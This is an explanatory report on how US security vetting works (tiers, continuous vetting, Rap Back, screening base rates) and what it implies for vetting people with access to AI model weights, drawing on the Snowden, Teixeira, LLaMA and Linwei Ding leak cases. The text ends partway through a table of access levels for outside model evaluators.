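The government is replacing the five tiers with three under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform programme it launched in 2018. The Low tier replaces Tier 1, the Moderate tier combines Tiers 2 and 3, and the High tier combines Tiers 4 and 5. Elena would need a High investigation for both her benefits post and the one with Top Secret access. Adjudicators would still decide separately whether she could see classified material.

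The stated reasons for moving to three tiers are mostly practical. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Implementation Strategy Endorsement* (2022) describes a model that would reduce duplication, speed up cases and make it easier for staff to move between agencies. Under the old system, someone moving from a Tier 4 post to a Tier 5 post had to fill out a different, longer form, even though investigators had already interviewed many of the same kinds of people.

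The boundaries between the old tiers were also confusing. ClearanceJobs (2015) pointed out that regulations required noncritical-sensitive posts (Tier 3) to count as moderate-risk public trust posts (Tier 2) as well. If Tier 2 required an interview, a Tier 3 investigation without one could not satisfy both sets of rules. DCSA no longer offers an optional interview at Tier 2, although flags in the paperwork can still lead to one.

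The government approved a three-tier standard in December 2008, according to ClearanceJobs' *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2025). Five-tier standards replaced it in 2012, so the current reform returns to roughly the earlier number.

The move to three tiers is years late. Under the 2022 strategy, investigation providers (the agencies authorised to conduct investigations) were expected to use three tiers in the 2024 fiscal year. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Federal Workforce* (2025) that delays to a new computer system had held up the transition. Of the 43 agencies to which the question applied, 42 told GAO that adapting their own computer systems to the reforms had been at least somewhat challenging.

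The change was still at an early stage in mid-2026. In April, the FBI became the first provider approved to offer investigations under the new standards, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which covers April to June. Elsewhere, the report lists two providers as having switched and four more as seeking approval. The council expects all providers to offer the new tiers by September 2027. DCSA's switch matters most because it handles nearly all cases.

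The five old tiers recorded both how deeply to check someone and whether the post involved national security. Once officials separated those questions, they concluded that three depths of investigation were enough. An AI company could likewise choose a few depths of checking and record separately whether someone may query a model, read its activations or hold its weights, so that a new kind of access would not require a new kind of background check.

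Having fewer tiers also means that some people are checked more thoroughly than their posts require, because each tier's check must be thorough enough for its most dangerous post. Vetting and access vary more in practice than the three tiers suggest, since agencies can add polygraphs and medical tests, and limit access within each tier. Three may not be the right number for AI. Officials chose it to make a workforce of millions easier to manage, and a laboratory with a few hundred people in sensitive posts may have less need to simplify.

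### How long vetting takes

Until 2026 the council measured speed using only the fastest 90% of investigations, an approach that Congress established in 2004. The report for April to June 2026 covers every completed case and includes the old measure for comparison. The figures for the whole process, which also includes paperwork and adjudication, still exclude the slowest 10% and lag by a quarter.

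| What the figure covers | Moderate risk, including Secret | High risk, including Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, fastest 90%, April–June 2026 | 49 days | 67 days |
| Investigation, all cases, April–June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process, fastest 90%, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |

The new method makes it possible to estimate how long the slowest cases take. If the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations averaged 67 days and all of them averaged 82, the slowest tenth must have averaged roughly 220 days. The same calculation gives about 130 days for moderate-risk investigations. Applicants with complicated histories, such as long periods abroad, may be more likely to be in the slowest tenth, and many AI researchers have such histories.

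Vetting has become faster recently, but the longer record is uneven. The reform's first phase cut the average Top Secret investigation from 411 days to 79 by March 2020, according to the 2022 strategy. GAO told Congress in 2026 that times for initial Top Secret clearances lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. On the old measure, high-risk investigations averaged 157 days between July and September 2025 and 67 days by spring 2026. DCSA's backlog has started to grow again, partly because automated record checks on people already in post produce cases that investigators have to follow up.

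All these figures need some caution. The council's supplementary metrics give 40 and 60 days where its main report gives 49 and 67, with no explanation for the difference. More seriously, according to the council's summary, GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness data it examined from agencies was inaccurate, and a third was wrong by more than 20%.

About 80% of people start work before the final decision, after a preliminary determination in which the agency reviews their forms, fingerprints and a few especially informative records while the investigation continues. The preliminary determination took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk posts and 24 for high-risk posts in April to June 2026, although only some agencies report the data. The agency accepts the risk that it may later discover something that would have ruled the person out. That risk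 is easier to accept for access that can be withdrawn than for a copy of a model's weights, which someone could keep after losing permission.

Outside evaluators had a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, less time than even a preliminary determination takes. The only American procedure that would have fit is the transfer of an existing approval, which takes two or three days when it works.

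## Continuous vetting under Trusted Workforce 2.0

For decades, US agencies reinvestigated people with Secret clearances every ten years and people with Top Secret clearances every five, according to the Department of War. As with the British reviews, the agencies learned little new about them between reinvestigations unless someone reported it.

Continuous vetting replaces this cycle with automated checks of records for as long as a person is in post. GAO's definition also includes data that agencies hold on their own staff and investigative work triggered by a particular date or event. For example, contractors' employees in national security posts now complete a questionnaire every five years instead of being reinvestigated, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*.

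The old cycle of reinvestigations has nearly ended. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the first three months of 2025 and 73 from April to June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June, with a few exceptions, but is still working through earlier orders.

### From an alert to a decision

According to GAO, Elena's agency can enrol her in DCSA's system, Mirador, or in a similar service from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Some agencies run their own programmes.

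Once a clearance holder is enrolled, software checks her criminal, financial, terrorism and foreign travel records, as well as public records such as court filings, at any time while she holds her clearance. The current stage of the programme covers seven record sources, according to ClearanceJobs. Her managers and her agency's insider threat staff also contribute reports.

Suppose Elena falls behind on the repayment plan for her old debts and a creditor wins a court judgment against her. The judgment produces an alert. According to Cleat's *Continuous Vetting Program Operations*, DCSA asked for alerts within 24 hours in a request to industry for a commercial records service. Current alert times may differ.

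DCSA staff first decide whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. The debt might belong to someone with the same name, or a thief might have borrowed in Elena's name. If the debt is hers, investigators gather the facts and an adjudicator decides what to do. DCSA may work with her to fix the problem, or suspend or revoke her clearance, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*.

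As at the first adjudication, debt alone rarely decides the outcome. DCSA wants to hear about it early so its analysts can understand the circumstances, according to Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for non-sensitive federal workforce*. Other alerts are more clear-cut, such as the fugitive arrest warrant for attempted murder that the system picked up in 2021, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*.

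An open alert can delay someone even if it leads to no action. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) quotes a manager at the defence contractor ManTech who said unresolved alerts had delayed employees moving to new positions. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors have asked DCSA to publish what kinds of alerts it receives and how long it takes to resolve them.

### Rap Back

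Rap Back, short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back, is the FBI service that reports new arrests. The FBI keeps an employee's fingerprints on file and compares them with other prints that reach its database. If police arrest the employee and send the new prints to the FBI, the match triggers a notice to the employee's agency. Without Rap Back, the agency would have to keep checking for new arrests.

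The service depends on fingerprints, so it should avoid most confusion between people who share a name. But it would probably miss an arrest in a country that does not send prints to the FBI, or an offence that did not lead to fingerprinting.

DCSA (2026) announced in February that it would extend Rap Back from a pilot group to contractors' staff generally, in three phases:

| Phase | Who it covers | Start | Cost to contractors |
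|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff whose fingerprints DCSA has held since 6 May 2018 or later | 1 April 2026 | None |
| 2 | Staff whose fingerprints the FBI has held since June 2010 or later | After phase 1 | None |
| 3 | Staff with no fingerprints on file | Not set | Possibly the cost of taking fingerprints |

The order depends more on convenience than on risk. Contractor employees without usable fingerprints wait longest, regardless of the secrets they handle, and some of them may have been cleared many years ago.

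Employees are notified about enrolment in Rap Back but do not have to sign anything new. Before the first phase, each contractor's security officer had to give cleared employees a set of FBI notices, known as advisements, and record doing so.

### What the published figures count

Official figures cover enrolment and alerts much better than they cover results. The table lists the main figures, who reports each one, and what to watch for.

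| Measure | Figure | Reported by | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | About 5 million | DCSA's request to industry, as Cleat summarises it | A round number |
| Share of the whole workforce due for enrolment | 78%, April–June 2026 | Performance Accountability Council | Low-risk staff have yet to join |
| Share of public trust staff without national security duties | 54%, April–June 2026 | Performance Accountability Council | Agencies are still correcting the size of this group |
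| New actionable alerts | 1.13 per 100 people enrolled, per quarter | Performance Accountability Council | Counts alerts, and one person may cause several |
| Time gained over the old cycle | 3 years for high-risk posts, 7 for moderate-risk | DCSA's estimate | No published method |
| Alerts awaiting investigation | Rose from 9,000 to 27,000, April–June 2026 | Performance Accountability Council | Unfinished cases at DCSA |
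| Share of alerts that proved valid | None published | | |
| People who lost access | None published | | |

An alert is "new" if nobody, including the person concerned, had already reported the matter. At 1.13 such alerts per 100 people each quarter, 5 million people would produce about 225,000 a year. In fiscal year 2021, continuous vetting produced 19,000 alerts on 14,000 contractor employees, and about 8,000 cases were new to the government, according to a ClearanceJobs blog.

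At the same rate, a laboratory with 300 people in sensitive posts could expect about 14 new alerts a year, which a small security team could handle. It would expect fewer than one alert for every 500 outside evaluators with two weeks of access. Continuous vetting is therefore much more useful for long-serving staff than for short-term visitors, provided that AI staff have debts and arrests about as often as government staff.

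Alert totals can rise without any change in the behaviour of the people being vetted. DCSA processed about 15,000 more alerts in the first three months of 2024, according to ClearanceJobs' *Clearance Reform Progress Report Shows Improvement on Key Metrics New NBIS Timelines* (2024), which attributes the increase to new enrolments and more reporting by staff. The Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting QPR FY24 Q2* also lists a large batch of investigative files and adjustments to the data sources as causes.

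Agencies also seem to count alerts differently. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them, according to Jamison. DCSA's quarterly totals have stayed below 180,000, although it covers far more people. The department probably counts raw matches that DCSA would discard before counting.

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems three years sooner for Top Secret holders and seven years sooner for Secret holders, according to a Performance Accountability Council report on late 2025. These figures look generous. If problems arose at random points in the old cycle, the average wait for the next reinvestigation would have been two and a half years for Top Secret holders and five for Secret holders. Late reinvestigations could account for the difference, but DCSA would need to publish its method to settle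 the point. The estimate also applies only to behaviour that the checks detect.

The missing figures are the most important ones for judging whether the system works. People outside government would need the share of alerts that proved valid to tell how often it wrongly flags people, and the number of suspensions and revocations to tell how often an alert led to action. Even a full count would not show how many harmful insiders produced no alert.

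The GAO audit that found errors in the figures on speed examined 305 clearance statistics for April to June 2024 and judged 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Among the statistics on continuous vetting, the share was 86%, according to GAO's data table.

### Delays and partial coverage

DCSA had enrolled all of the Defense Department's clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, by October 2021. Since then the programme has missed most of its target dates for everyone else.

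| Step | Date in the early 2024 plan | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol all public trust staff | September 2024 | 54% enrolled |
| Start enrolling low-risk staff | October 2024 | July–September 2027 |
| Enrol everyone | March 2026 | September 2028 |

Much of the delay comes from the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the unfinished computer system that also held up the move to three tiers. In GAO's survey of 45 agencies, 15 named NBIS delays or limitations as an obstacle, and eight named delays in enrolling particular groups. According to Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told*, GAO told a House hearing in February 2026 that the system still had no reliable delivery schedule. DCSA had also lacked a permanent director since September 2025, and the department did not announce one until May.

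Continuous vetting has three stages, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0, each with fuller checks than the last. National security staff are at 1.5. The Performance Accountability Council expects them to reach 2.0 in the 2028 fiscal year if the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) IT system is ready.

In its report for April to June 2026, the council rated progress on managing risk "Poor", down from "Fair" in its report on late 2025. It blamed the lower rating on delays to improvements in continuous vetting.

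Enrolment figures overstate how many people the government is fully checking. In a note about public trust staff, DCSA's director confirmed to GAO that the agency was not continuously vetting everyone on the system. In 2024, checks on public trust staff left out credit data and fingerprints, according to Biometric Update. Most of these staff have since moved to stage 1.5, which draws on more sources. The percentage enrolled may also jump without any new enrolments, because agencies are recounting their public trust staff after cuts to the federal workforce, and a smaller total would raise the percentage.

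The next large group to be enrolled is the low-risk workforce, such as people who need only a building pass and a computer account. OPM issued planning guidance in August 2025, and enrolment should begin in the last quarter of fiscal year 2027. Because these people could do the least damage, enrolling them means the government is choosing near-universal coverage over strict grading by risk. Automation makes this cheaper, because adding a name to a record search costs far less than sending an investigator.

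Agencies and contractors disagree about how much the system helps. At least 31 of the 45 agencies told GAO that enrolling their national security staff had helped them reduce risk, save money or work more efficiently. An estimated 22% of contractors said the wider reforms had improved their ability to manage risk when bringing in staff, while 45% saw no change. About a third of contractors had difficulty getting information about investigations into alerts on their own employees. These answers don't measure how many insiders the system caught.

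### What records miss

Automated checks find events that an institution has recorded, such as an arrest, a missed loan payment or a border crossing, so they can miss someone who becomes dangerous without any of these.

Suppose a foreign intelligence officer befriends Elena at a conference and later offers her cash for a copy of her agency's files. Her travel record shows an ordinary trip. If she spends the cash on restaurants, no bank reports anything unusual. A large deposit might trigger an alert, but a careful officer would tell her not to deposit the money.

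ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2022) suggests that automated checks are better at finding problems that appear in police files. It compares DCSA's most common issues with those behind denials and revocations at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears contested cases. Foreign influence ranked third at the appeals office but was not among DCSA's top five, which were finances, personal conduct, crime, drugs and alcohol. The comparison is weak evidence at most, because the two bodies handle different mixes of cases.

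A change of conviction leaves even less trace. An engineer who comes to believe that the public has a right to a secret document, or to a company's model, may have no debts or criminal record. In the old Top Secret reinvestigation, an investigator interviewed the holder and people who knew them, and a friend might have mentioned the change. To detect it, continuous vetting has the holder's own answers to a questionnaire every five years and reports from colleagues. It may therefore gather less information about this kind of insider than the old system did, even though it finds debts and arrests much sooner.

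### Records and activity

Continuous vetting checks a person's records, while activity monitoring tracks what they do on an organisation's computers, including which files they open, how much they copy and where they send it. DCSA says its vetting "complements" an agency's own work on insider threats, so an agency that relied on DCSA alone would miss what people do on its computers.

Activity monitoring and record checks detect different things. If Elena copied 200,000 benefit records to a memory stick, activity monitoring could flag the transfer within minutes, while a search of credit and criminal records would find nothing. If she ran up gambling debts, record checks might show them months before she was tempted to steal anything, while her computer logs would look normal. An agency needs someone to combine the information from both. In early 2024, ODNI missed its target date for a policy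 on sharing insider threat information about contractors' employees, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

A private laboratory could run its own activity monitoring because it owns the machines. It could log every query to an unreleased model, every read of the model's activations and every attempt to move a file as large as the model's weights. It could monitor outside researchers who work through its interface in the same way, without knowing anything about their finances.

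A private employer acting alone could copy only part of continuous vetting. Commercial services already track new criminal records, bankruptcies, liens and court judgments, as Thomson Reuters' *Detect emerging risks across your customer, vendor, and third-party relationships* advertises. DCSA has also looked to industry for public records. But the employer generally cannot search the government's terrorism files or enroll its staff in Rap Back. It would also need a lawful basis for monitoring employees' records, and the rules vary between countries.

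Government contractors can partly get around this because DCSA checks their cleared employees. A laboratory with government contracts would gain coverage only for staff whose government work required a clearance, and it might struggle to find out what an alert was about.

The laboratory can monitor activity only on its own systems. If it gives a researcher a copy of the weights to run on her own machine, it can no longer see what she does with them, and it could not learn this from arrest or credit records either.

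## Leaks by people who had been approved for access

Deep vetting can miss people who later leak. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both passed the investigation for a Top Secret clearance before they leaked US government secrets. Two AI cases involved no government clearance. In 2023 the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA spread across the internet about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. At Google, an engineer named Linwei Ding spent about a year copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems.

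### Edward Snowden

Snowden worked for contractors as a systems administrator at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he removed about 1.5 million classified documents in 2012 and 2013. He gave some of them to journalists.

He obtained his first Top Secret clearance in 2005 for a job at the reception desk of a University of Maryland research centre. The investigators' only adverse finding was that a woman who knew him did not recommend him for access to secrets. A counsellor recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph test, which measures reactions such as heart rate while a person answers questions.

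Clearer warnings about Edward Snowden came after he joined the CIA as a junior technician in 2006. A supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. He altered the software for his own performance review, and later flew home from a foreign posting against orders.

In 2009 Snowden moved to an NSA contractor. The NSA looked him up in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, found nothing adverse and approved him. A flag appeared in his record about three weeks after the search, but the database did not alert the NSA. The CIA refused him access in 2010 because of the flag, but by early 2012 he was working on NSA systems again.

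The government reinvestigated Edward Snowden in 2011 and again found nothing adverse. The investigator did not speak to his CIA supervisors, confirm that he had worked there, or check Snowden's account of a past security violation. The only character references were his mother and girlfriend, both of whom he had named. A later government review called the investigation incomplete.

Snowden's case is better evidence for carrying out the standard investigation properly than for adding a deeper one. If asked, his CIA supervisors would have described a difficult employee, which might have cost him the post or led to closer supervision. But the committee could not say whether the NSA would have treated him differently had it known about the flag. A colleague remembered him saying that the government had gone too far with surveillance, but many law-abiding people said the same.

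Technical controls had a better chance than vetting of catching Snowden. He began mass downloads in July 2012, about three weeks after managers reprimanded him over an angry email. He copied web pages in bulk with common tools, used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' drives and persuaded several colleagues to share their credentials. The volume of copying set off no alarm because moving large numbers of files was part of his job. When another administrator asked why his storage was so full, he gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

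The committee concluded that fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced or stopped the theft. The NSA could have detected misuse of the copying tools, disabled removable drives for staff who did not need them, and required a second person to approve transfers to such drives.

The committee was hostile to Snowden and did not interview him or his colleagues. His lawyer, Ben Wizner, called its report dishonest and denied that anyone had credibly shown harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Congressional report finds Edward Snowden did 'tremendous damage' to US*. That dispute is mainly about his motives and the damage, but the account of the failed reinvestigation comes from government counterintelligence officials, who had little reason to exaggerate it.

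### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira was a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, a reserve force. The government cleared him for Top Secret and compartmented information in June 2021. The FBI believes he began posting secrets to a group on Discord, an online chat service, as early as February 2022. Agents arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

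Teixeira's background investigation turned up some negative information, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). Adjudicators weighed his whole record and cleared him, but nobody passed the information to his unit. The Inspector General thought that the unit might have acted sooner if it had known, and that he could have been a candidate for closer monitoring.

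The unit had plenty of later evidence of its own. Colleagues noticed four incidents:

| Date | What colleagues saw | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira viewing intelligence on a Top Secret network | Told his supervisor; wrote nothing down |
| 15 September 2022 | Teixeira viewing intelligence again and copying something onto a note | Told him to shred the note and stop; did not verify that he had |
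| 25 October 2022 | Detailed questions and answers at a briefing, apparently drawing on secrets he did not need | Ordered him to stop; wrote a memo |
| 30 January 2023 | Teixeira viewing intelligence again | Wrote a memo; gave security officials a much milder account |

Three people in Jack Teixeira's unit deliberately withheld details about him that they knew they had a duty to report, according to CBS News. Some in the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". The Inspector General estimated that a full report could have shortened the leak by several months. The Air National Guard later took action against 15 people.

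The unit had also stopped enforcing need to know. Teixeira maintained the network and did not need to read the intelligence on it, but many colleagues thought a clearance and a login entitled him to read anything he could find. Managers encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. At night he could work unsupervised for hours, and nobody monitored what he printed.

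A deeper background check would probably not have helped much, because Teixeira had already undergone the deepest standard investigation and it had found something concerning. The problem was that the people who saw him every day did not know what the investigators knew, and security officials did not know what his colleagues had seen. An AI company could have the same problem with an engineer who maintains the servers that store a model's weights, and who needs to keep the machines running but may have no reason to open or copy the files.

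### Meta's LLaMA weights

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered its weights for non-commercial research to people at universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories. Meta reviewed applications case by case and sent approved applicants a download link. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to a copy on the online forum 4chan, where anyone could download it.

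Nobody has publicly established who leaked the model. It may have been an approved researcher, or someone who got hold of an approved researcher's files or link. Meta said at the time that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and that it would continue sharing the model with researchers.

Meta's criteria concerned whether an applicant belonged to a suitable organisation and had a research purpose. Such a check can exclude people with no connection to research, but it reveals little about whether a researcher will keep the files private. Even a researcher with good intentions might give a copy to a colleague, who might pass it on.

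The number of copies also matters. If each recipient independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

As an invented example, if one recipient in 1,000 would leak, a company that gives copies of a model to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of at least one leak. Vetting that halved each person's risk would reduce this to 39%, as would giving copies to half as many people. Giving copies to only 50 people would reduce the chance to about 5% with no extra vetting.

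Deeper vetting might therefore have delayed the leak, but it would have been an expensive way to protect a model that Meta was sending to so many outsiders. The failure was Meta's decision to let people download the weights, after which it could neither see nor stop further copying.

The harm also appears to have been limited. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised Meta in June 2023 for releasing LLaMA too freely, but in July the company released the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Meta evidently considered wide access to a model of that ability acceptable, so interviewing each applicant's friends and neighbours would have been out of proportion to the risk as the company saw it.

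### Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019, after he worked for several other technology companies in California. Published accounts of the case do not describe what Google checked before hiring him. His job gave him access to confidential information about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Prosecutors accused him of taking some of this information, but not a model's weights.

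According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that Ding uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. In 2023, he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in China to develop systems for training AI models.

Prosecutors said that Ding did not tell Google about either company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. They also said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his ID card several times to make it look as if he was at the office.

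A deeper check on the engineer in 2019 would probably have found no sign of a plan to steal, because the known uploads began three years later. The US citizenship requirement for clearances would normally have disqualified him, but it would also have excluded honest foreign engineers.

Checks during Ding's employment had a better chance of catching him. Google could have asked staff each year about outside work and searched company registers for the names of those with the most sensitive access. Ding could have lied, but a search might have found the company he founded. Monitoring uploads was the most direct control, but it either missed a year of transfers or did not lead anyone to stop them. The 2024 indictment accused him of disguising the transfers by pasting material into a notes application and converting it to PDF files.

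A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the theft, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

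On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison for the trade secret offences, more than the usual range of zero to six months. The judge called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" at the sentencing, but his August ruling had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing against the ruling on espionage, according to an Israeli news report, Kikar HaShabbat's *ארה"ב זועמת*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. MiraclePlus denies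 having invested in Zhisuan.

### How insiders develop

Ding's timeline resembles that of most known spies, who appear to have decided to spy only after they were hired. PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that researches personnel security, has studied more than 200 Americans convicted of espionage-related offences since the Second World War. All but one seem to have entered government service without meaning to spy. The exception was Ana Montes, an intelligence analyst who worked for Cuba.

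The others later developed money problems, grievances or divided loyalties. Even a perfect investigation on the day they joined could have found vulnerabilities but no plan to spy, because they had not yet formed one.

These figures are biased because researchers can study only spies who passed vetting and were later caught. If investigators had turned away every applicant who already meant harm, the record would look the same, with almost everyone turning after approval. The finding is strong evidence that initial vetting is not enough, but weak evidence of how many applicants who already mean harm it keeps out.

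Prediction is also difficult because espionage is rare. More than 20 million people have held US clearances since the war, and about one in 100,000 is known to have spied. PERSEREC's researchers consider these too few cases to build a reliable statistical model of who will spy. The true rate must be higher, since some spies escape detection. Theft of unclassified information is more common, but people steal for many reasons, including money, revenge, ideology and vanity, and some plan for years while others act on a sudden opportunity.

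Colleagues often notice worrying behaviour first. In most of the cases researchers have reviewed, someone in the organisation knew about it and either did not report it or reported it to someone who handled it badly, as happened in Teixeira's unit. People hold back because they don't want to inform on a friend, get a colleague fired or suffer retaliation. An AI company might therefore gain more from a reporting process that staff trust than from asking job applicants more questions.

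Activity monitoring has gaps as well. In another PERSEREC study, 73% of insiders who took sensitive material used no technical means, usually hiding it in a bag or their clothing, and 11 memorised the information. Nobody can memorise a large model's weights, so a company is more likely to notice theft of the weights than a government is to notice a missing sheet of paper.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

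When very few people mean harm, even an accurate test flags mostly innocent people. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. The council assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest employee about nine times in ten. It thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate.

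An examiner can set the test so that a slightly suspicious result counts as a failure, or so that only a very suspicious one does.

| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | About 20 |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses most of the spies. A test that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly without catching any spies.

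A short formula gives the last column. If *b* is the share of people who are spies, *s* the share of spies the test catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, the number of innocent people flagged for each spy caught is:

(1 − *b*) × *f* ÷ (*b* × *s*)

At the sensitive setting, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16, which gives roughly 200 false alarms for each correct detection. A more accurate test would raise *s* or lower *f*, but *s* can never exceed 1, so when *b* is tiny, only a very low *f* can greatly reduce that ratio.

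The council concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees of the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Its estimates came from 57 studies, all about lies concerning a specific event, such as a mock crime. Screening questions are vaguer and cover a person's whole past, and a trained spy may know how to beat the test.

### Three hundred AI researchers

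The table below repeats the calculation for a laboratory with 300 researchers. It assumes a check as accurate as the council's hypothetical test, with the same two settings, and three rates of misuse. The lowest is the rate of convicted spies among clearance holders, the middle one is the council's, and the highest is an invented figure for a laboratory that foreign intelligence services target heavily.

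| Assumed share who would misuse access | Expected number among 300 | Expected number caught, sensitive setting | Innocent people flagged, sensitive setting | Innocent people flagged per misuser caught: sensitive | Innocent people flagged per misuser caught: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 2.4 | 48 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 48 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.0024 | 48 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

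The laboratory would flag about 48 innocent researchers at the sensitive setting, whichever misuse rate is right. At the strict setting it would flag about one innocent person but miss four misusers in five. At the middle rate there is a 74% chance that the laboratory employs nobody who would misuse access, in which case every flag is a mistake. If the highest rate is right, checking looks much more worthwhile, so the case for deep vetting depends heavily on the misuse rate, which nobody has measured.

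Background investigations differ from polygraph tests, and nobody has published comparable error rates for them. They also allow better follow-up. An investigator who finds a debt can ask for bank records, as an adjudicator would. The council noted that doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests because a more accurate second test can clear the healthy patients, and that no such second test existed for the polygraph.

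The harm from a false alarm depends on how the laboratory responds. Following up 48 flags with private conversations and closer looks at computer activity is a nuisance, but refusing everyone flagged loses the laboratory about one researcher in six for almost no gain in security.

### Deterrence

A defender of vetting can reply that these calculations include only the people a check catches. Some people with something to hide never apply, and others behave better because they expect to be checked. If an applicant reads the questionnaire and withdraws, the agency has no record of any leak this prevented. It also never learns whether someone it refused would have become a spy.

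The National Research Council judged that polygraph screening probably had some value in deterring violations, discouraging unsuitable applicants and prompting people to admit misconduct. It based this judgement on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, and did not measure how many violations screening had prevented.

A check's deterrent effect depends on what people believe about it, which may differ from its actual accuracy. A check that people fear could therefore benefit a laboratory even if it caught few people. But the council warned that managers may also come to trust the check and relax other safeguards. Screening can also drive away skilled staff who fear a false accusation.

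Several convicted spies told researchers that they had treated the five years between reinvestigations as an opportunity, and some spied more because they meant to leave before the next one. The prospect of a check clearly worried them, but it only changed when they spied. Continuous vetting removes the predictable gap, so it may deter spying better than the old cycle.

Teixeira reportedly worried that colleagues would catch him copying out secrets at work, so he began taking documents home to photograph. Snowden passed a counterintelligence polygraph only months before his mass downloads began. These examples do not settle whether checks deter leaks, because anyone the checks deterred would not be among the leakers.

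A large change in policy could in principle better test whether polygraphs deter spying. After the council's report, the Energy Department cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If polygraphs deter spying, it should have increased among the employees who were no longer tested.

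There are too few convicted spies to measure deterrence by counting them. At the rate among all clearance holders, 20,000 employees would include about 0.2 convicted spies, so even a doubling would probably be undetectable. An AI company with a few hundred researchers could not detect deterrence by counting thefts either. It could count how many applicants withdraw when they learn about a check and ask some of them why, but the people it most wants to deter would be the least likely to answer honestly.

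## What a person can do with weights, activations or fine-tuning access

A developer cannot measure how many applicants would misuse access to its models, but it can work out what any one of them could do with that access. This depends mostly on whether the person can copy what they receive, whether the developer can withdraw it later, whether the developer can see how it is used, and what it lets the person do that the public cannot already do.

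Researchers published two schemes in 2026 for grading outsiders' access to AI models. Both help answer these questions, but each groups together kinds of access for which the answers differ. A laboratory that based its vetting directly on either scheme would probably check some people too much and others too little.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues designed their scale for outside teams that test models for dangerous abilities. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it. AL2 includes everything in AL1, and AL3 includes everything in AL2.

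| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to a version without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Standing instructions to the model, topics left out of its training data, how its filters work | At least 20 working days | A minor update, or a model with little potential for large-scale harm |
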